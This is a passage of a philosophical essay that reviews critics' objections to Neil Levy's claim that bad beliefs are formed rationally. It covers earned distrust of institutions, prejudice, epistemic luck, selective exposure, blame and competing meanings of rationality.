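There is also some doubt about how much of the problem pollution causes. Williams told Nautilus that misinformation makes up a negligible share of what most people see in North America and much of Europe, and that its heavy consumers are mostly strong partisans already. Levy's notion of pollution is broader and includes fake institutions and the scandals of real ones. But if people seek out sources that support what they want to believe, new polluters will replace any that reformers remove. Cardiff University's *The Social Roots of Irrationality* recommends changing social incentives instead, so that people gain approval for reasoning well.

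### Distrust that institutions have earned

Cleaner signals will not help if people have good reason to distrust the institutions behind them. Iizuka and Kobayashi criticise Levy for overlooking what they call participatory injustice, which occurs when others deny members of a group the chance to help produce knowledge. When scientists ignore a community's testimony, they may miss evidence, and the community learns that scientists do not take its concerns seriously. Levy concedes that he should have included this among the problems to solve. He says that people whom professionals have ignored or exploited are rational to distrust them.

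Scientists repeatedly assured the residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside a buried chemical dump, that their homes were safe, and the residents struggled to convince officials otherwise. *When is it rational to distrust scientists* (2026) concludes that the residents' distrust was warranted, because the scientists either reasoned badly or held different values from the people whose health was at stake. A scientist who judges whether a house is safe has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the family living in it may reasonably disagree.

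Levy now gives this kind of distrust a larger role in explaining bad beliefs. He points out that distrust of official health advice is highest in groups with the worst health, and that doctors have neglected some of these groups or used them in unethical experiments. Conspiracy theories also appeal most to people who have little say in decisions. He says institutions that want such people to believe them should care about their welfare, and do so visibly.

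## What follows if bad believers are rational

If people can have good reason to trust unreliable sources, they can also have good reason to believe terrible things. Several contributors to the symposium on *Bad Beliefs* thought this and similar consequences counted against Levy's view. He accepts most of these consequences but does not think they refute his view.

### White supremacists and reformers

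Dan Williams, who explains bad beliefs by incentives, argues roughly as follows:

1. On Levy's view, laypeople reason well when they defer to the authorities their society recognises and to the people around them.
2. In some societies the authorities have taught white supremacy, and most people have agreed.
3. An ordinary person in such a society would therefore reason well by believing it.
4. A reformer would be setting her own judgment against the authorities, and so would reason badly.

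His example of a reformer is Mary Wollstonecraft, the eighteenth-century writer who rejected the elite consensus that women had inferior minds.

In his *Response to Commentators*, Levy says he is willing to accept both conclusions. He defends the one about white supremacists by describing their evidence, which is that everyone they trust agrees with them and that they rarely meet members of the oppressed group except where those people have to act servile. Oppression also creates evidence that seems to justify it, by denying people education and making selfishness a way to survive. If the poor have to live crammed into slums, Levy says, it will not be hard to find signs that they are grasping and dirty.

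But such signs are poor evidence. If nine in ten families would be dirty without running water, whatever their characters, then dirt in a slum without running water is no evidence about character. An observer who does not know about the water could reasonably draw the wrong conclusion, but one who knows and does not consider it is weighing her evidence badly. Many people who benefited from oppression knew how the oppressed had to live.

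The main support for the ideology must then be testimony. Levy thinks people usually check whether a speaker is competent and means them well, and white authorities generally did mean white laypeople well. But those authorities profited from the arrangements the ideology justified. Philosophers who advise laypeople on judging experts tell them to discount anyone with a stake in whether a claim is true, so a careful listener would have had some reason for doubt.

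Levy is less willing to accept the conclusion about reformers than he first suggests, because he denies that Wollstonecraft was irrational. He says she was in a rare position where orthodox opinion rationally carried less weight for her than for most women. He draws on the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued in 2017 that social conditions help determine whether oppressed people develop the concepts they need to understand their oppression. Segregation in the United States allowed black people to exchange and test ideas with others they had good reason to trust. White women found this harder because patriarchal ideology kept them apart. Levy expects the beneficiaries of oppression to accept it rationally, since they hear few opposing voices they have reason to trust. The oppressed are better placed to see what is wrong, because it is harder to convince them that the people spreading the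 ideology have their interests at heart.

Wollstonecraft's life gives this explanation some support. She had run a school and worked as a governess, and she belonged to a circle of radical writers around her publisher, Joseph Johnson, so she knew how girls were taught and had people to test her ideas with. But anyone who had noticed how little schooling girls received could have thought of her central argument in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), that women seemed weak-minded largely because they had so little education. She may therefore have differed from her contemporaries partly in how well she used evidence they shared.

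Ema Sullivan-Bissett raises a related problem in her review of the book. She asks what Levy would say about someone who succeeded by cultivating intellectual virtues in a poor epistemic environment, and suspects that he would find a way to credit that person's network. If he infers that successful dissenters had unusual evidence just because they were right, no dissenter can count against his view. To avoid this, he would need to describe a dissenter's evidence first and then ask what most people would have concluded from it.

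The example also shows a weakness in Levy's original account, in which bad belief depends on conflict with the recognised authorities. On that account, the white supremacist in Williams's society does not hold a bad belief, because the authorities there agree, but Wollstonecraft did, because she disagreed with the authorities of her time. In *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, Levy instead requires that the overwhelming weight of evidence be against the belief and that the believer be well placed to know this. He says this can cover racist and sexist beliefs that rest on empirical claims about differences between groups. The change avoids the odd result that Wollstonecraft held a bad belief, but it does not answer Williams's objection, which is about what counts as rational.

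### Prejudice that survives counterexamples

The philosopher Endre Begby had already defended a similar view of prejudice in *The Epistemology of Prejudice* (2013), and he developed it in the book *Prejudice* (2021). He discusses Solomon, a character invented by Nomy Arpaly. Solomon grows up in a small, isolated farming community and believes that women are much worse than men at abstract thinking. None of the women he knows does any, and everyone around him shares his view. Arpaly thinks he is not especially irrational while he stays at home, but would become so if he went to university, met brilliant women and kept his belief.

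Begby thinks that even then Solomon might be rational. A belief about what women are generally like allows for exceptions, and one would expect to find them at a university. Begby also describes what he calls evidential preemption. Suppose Solomon's father, whom he trusts, tells him that professors will wrongly say women are as able as men. Solomon takes the professors' opinion into account then, and sides with his father. When the professors later say what his father predicted, he learns nothing new.

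Levy needs to explain how a person can know that experts disagree with her and still be unmoved. She may have been given a reason to distrust them. A climate sceptic, for example, may have heard from a trusted commentator that scientists would report warming to protect their grants.

This kind of rational prejudice has limits, though. Suppose Solomon thinks that talented men outnumber talented women by ten to one, and he finds that 10 of the 20 best students in his year are women. If he were right and the university chose students purely on talent, the chance of finding at least that many women would be about three in a million. He can treat some women as exceptions, but he cannot reasonably ignore how many there are. To keep his belief, he would have to think that the university strongly favours women, and he would need evidence for that too.

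Begby's claim is also more modest than Levy's. He argues that there are many rational ways to arrive at a prejudice, whereas Levy argues that most people with bad beliefs arrived at them rationally. Solomon's case shows that someone can arrive at a prejudice rationally, but psychologists would have to find out how often this happens.

### Good and bad luck

Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio (2023), in *What is left of irrationality?*, object that Levy makes rationality a matter of luck. In his example of corn and pellagra, Indigenous Americans did well to follow a custom without asking why, while Europeans needed someone to ask questions. So people should sometimes copy a custom faithfully and sometimes question it. But good and bad customs look alike to the people who follow them, because they understand neither. Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio think people need "good old fashioned individual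 rationality" to tell them apart. If Levy denies that individuals can do this, then people with good beliefs have them because they were born in the right place.

Levy agrees that it is luck whether a rational person ends up with good or bad beliefs. He thinks experts are in the same position, since a scientist may be unable to tell whether she is improving a sound theory or patching up a bad one.

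Part of this is hard to deny. Two equally careful people can end up with very different beliefs about disease because one was born after the discovery of germs, an advantage nobody earns. Individual traits could still matter, and Levy allows that intellectual virtues play a small part, but he doubts that people differ much in most of them. The one trait he thinks may matter a good deal is arrogance, and he attributes differences in arrogance to social status and the penalties people face for displaying it.

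Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio suggest a course between ignoring a strange claim and investigating it alone. A person can keep the claim in mind, notice who else mentions it, and ask someone well informed if she meets one. Humble and sociable people would do this better because they listen to more kinds of people. Levy replies that his typical conservative may already do something similar, since she stays alert to dissent among experts she trusts.

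Mixing in several social circles could matter, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose 30 percent of social circles are badly misinformed about vaccines. A woman who takes her views from one circle has a 30 percent chance of being misled. If she belongs to three circles and chose none of them for their opinions, the chance that all three are misinformed is only about 3 percent. In most other cases the circles will disagree, which should at least make her doubtful. Levy could answer that her sociability comes from her upbringing, which was also luck. That may be true, but her sociability would still distinguish her from a less sociable neighbour with the same surroundings.

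### Choosing what to hear

People choose some of their evidence by choosing whom they mix with. Stephen Gadsby argues that a person can make this choice irrationally even if she then weighs everything she hears correctly. He criticises two presidents for avoiding dissent. Lyndon Johnson was known for firing people who disagreed with him, and George W. Bush refused to meet critics of the war in Iraq, including experts with first-hand experience of it. Gadsby thinks they were irrational because they were deciding policy, which required them to seek out the truth. He does not apply this standard to everyone, and sees nothing wrong with people choosing their friends at the pub for their jokes and their willingness to buy a round, even though those friends will influence their beliefs.

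Gadsby also thinks people now have more control over what they hear than Levy allows. When most news came from newspapers and television, people had a limited choice of sources. Online, a person's clicks, likes and shares help determine what she sees next. Levy thinks it is too hard for laypeople to recognise a polluted environment, but Gadsby says that in many cases it is easy.

Levy defends the presidents on the grounds that each correctly expected opponents to make him less confident. This is hard to reconcile with his description of himself as a Bayesian "of some sort", in a message quoted in Schliesser's (2022) review of *Bad Beliefs*. Suppose a Bayesian president is 70 percent confident that a war is going well. He thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a frank report will be encouraging, which would raise his confidence to 90 percent. To be consistent, he must expect a discouraging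 report to lower it to 40 percent, since 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. The report may lower his confidence, but he cannot consistently expect it to do so on average. If he does, he should already be less confident, unless he thinks he will misjudge what he hears.

The exception may apply to Levy's own refusal to listen to climate sceptics, since he thinks laypeople easily lose knowledge when they take on technical arguments. But applying it here weakens his thesis. He knows in advance that he could not answer a clever sceptic's argument and that specialists probably could. If he would still lose much confidence on hearing one, he would be giving it more weight than it deserved.

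### Blame

Levy thinks people have little control over their beliefs and therefore little responsibility for them. They can direct their attention and gather evidence, he argues, but their existing beliefs determine how they do both. Someone will look for new sources only if she has some reason to doubt her present ones, and normally those sources give her none, so nobody can reasonably expect her to leave them. Levy writes that it is "not far from the truth" that beliefs happen to people. He considers this reduced responsibility an advantage of his view, though critics consider it a drawback.

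Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio think Levy leaves out the choice of whom to trust. A devout Christian in a science class knows that evolution is the accepted view, and rejects it because it conflicts with her values. Some people reject a claim because the authorities endorse it, or because they like knowing something that others do not. Clearer marks of expertise would then help such people decide what to reject. Murphy-Hollies and Caporuscio conclude that believers bear some responsibility for these choices, but they also want social changes that would stop people from feeling alienated.

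Levy's argument for excusing bad believers applies equally to anything else people do. A driver who never has his brakes checked also acts on his existing beliefs, including the belief that his brakes are fine. Levy may welcome this comparison, since he argued in *Hard Luck* (2011) that luck undermines moral responsibility in general. Readers who think the driver is to blame will need another reason to excuse the believer.

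One could say that responsibility depends on whether a person had reason, from her own point of view, to check further. Parents who refuse a vaccine usually know that their doctor disagrees and that their child could become seriously ill if they are wrong. That gives them a reason to check, even if they trust the people who warned them against the vaccine. Someone who casually repeats at dinner that the climate is not changing has much less reason to check, although the belief is just as false.

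Begby argues that people can be accountable for the harm their prejudices cause even if they formed those prejudices rationally, whereas Levy doesn't separate the two questions. Otherwise, Begby says, victims would unfairly have to show that the people who harmed them could have known better. An employer who turned away qualified women because of a sincere and reasonable mistake might still owe them something. If Begby is right, calling bad believers rational excuses less than either Levy or his critics assume.

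### Three ways to be rational

Several of these disputes depend on what "rational" means. It can mean that a belief fits the believer's evidence, that it fits the evidence available to everyone, or that it comes from a reliable method. A belief can meet one of these standards and fail another, as some of Levy's own examples show.

| Case | Fits the believer's own evidence | Fits all the available evidence | Reliable method |
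|---|---|---|---|
| The visitor follows the altered map | Yes | No | Usually, but not this time |
| A detective blames a suspect out of prejudice, and an unread report supports her | No | Yes | No |
| An investor follows dice that a benevolent God has secretly arranged | No | No | Yes |
| A sceptic trusts a misinformed community, as Levy describes her | Yes | No | No |
| A layperson accepts climate science because her well-informed friends do | Yes | Yes | Yes |

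Levy needs only the standard in the first column and the requirement that the person respond to the evidence *as* evidence. In *The Epistemic Environment*, he calls a detective misled by planted evidence wrong but rational. Bad beliefs cannot meet the standard in the second column, since Levy says in his preface that the totality of the evidence does not justify them. He does not need reliability either, since he told Schliesser that a process is rational because of how it processes information.

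Externalists in epistemology hold that whether a belief is justified can depend on facts outside the believer's perspective, such as whether her method is reliable. In *Radical Externalism*, Amia Srinivasan supports this with cases of what she calls bad ideology. In one, a woman in rural India believes that she deserves her husband's beatings, because her parents, elders and friends all say so and she has never heard otherwise. Srinivasan thinks this belief is clearly unjustified. Levy can agree that it is unjustified in the externalist sense and still call the woman rational, because she responded reasonably to the evidence she had. The disagreement is then mostly about whether this kind of justification or rationality matters more. Both views direct attention to the people who misled her.

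A more serious worry is that almost any belief could pass Levy's test. Two people who hear the same doctor can reasonably change their beliefs in opposite directions if one thinks the doctor is usually right and the other thinks he is usually wrong. If the test allows people to start with any opinion about whom to trust, hardly anyone will fail it. In his 2026 article, Levy says that apparent bias seems to disappear once researchers account for people's prior beliefs, and that there is not yet a decisive way to tell motivated reasoning from Bayesian updating. That makes his view harder to refute but also gives less reason to prefer it.

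The word "rational" still excludes the prejudiced detective, people whose estimates follow a number from a wheel of fortune, and people who keep trusting feedback they knew from the start was fake. It also excludes starting opinions about whom to trust that have no basis in a person's experience, if Levy insists on this. He uses the word to decide between two explanations of bad beliefs, and so between trying to improve people's reasoning and trying to improve their sources. It does not separate people who accept climate science from people who reject it, and Levy does not want it to.

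Levy has also softened his wording. In the book, he attributed bad beliefs in central cases to "wholly" rational processes, while in the 2026 article he calls most people, including bad believers, "broadly" rational. The newer claim is easier to defend, but it allows for a moderate amount of bias, and most of the psychologists he opposes also think people reason fairly well most of the time.

### Arguing alone for deference

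The tension that Levy admits between his advice and his method amounts to an argument against his own book:

1. Outside their own narrow fields, people should defer to the consensus of experts.
2. There is a nearly universal consensus in favour of individual reasoning.
3. Levy does not claim to have the expertise that would entitle him to set that consensus aside.
4. He should therefore accept it, but he has written a book against it.

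Levy points to the research he builds on, and says that the problem affects philosophy in general, because philosophers try to see how everything fits together at a time when most researchers know one small area well. He has also never told anyone to rely on higher-order evidence *instead* of direct evidence. He still thinks that "the tension remains unresolved", and jokingly asks readers to adopt his view so that he can comfortably recommend deferring to the new orthodoxy.

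Levy did not return to the problem in his 2023 reply to critics or his 2026 article, and the reply makes it more serious. He says there that people should avoid trespassing on fields outside their expertise, but his own argument covers psychology, cultural evolution, politics and epistemology.

Levy could give a better answer than any of these by using his condition that experts must first test a consensus thoroughly. Nobody has tested the superiority of individual reasoning as scientists have tested climate change. He says that nobody has a right to great confidence where there is no such consensus. He also says, about the early Covid debate, that dissent may help a community reach the truth even if the dissenter would do better to defer. On this view, he may argue for his thesis as long as he does not hold it too firmly.

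Levy may also overstate how much consensus he is defying. Worsnip calls it a truism in current epistemology that individuals depend on others, and by 2026 Levy himself called his view, that people rationally believe what they hear from those they trust, "utterly banal". Even Kant, whose call to think for oneself Levy treats as the classic statement of individualism, was less of an individualist than that suggests. Levy reports in a footnote to the 2026 article that Kant thought it a moral and rational failing to distrust testimony without good reason, though only when the testimony was about things one could in principle have observed.

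This supports Levy's claim that people should rely on one another, but not his more contested claim that most climate sceptics and vaccine refusers are reasoning well. Few experts agree with the second claim, so a layperson who followed his advice would wait to see what psychologists and epistemologists thought of his arguments before accepting it.
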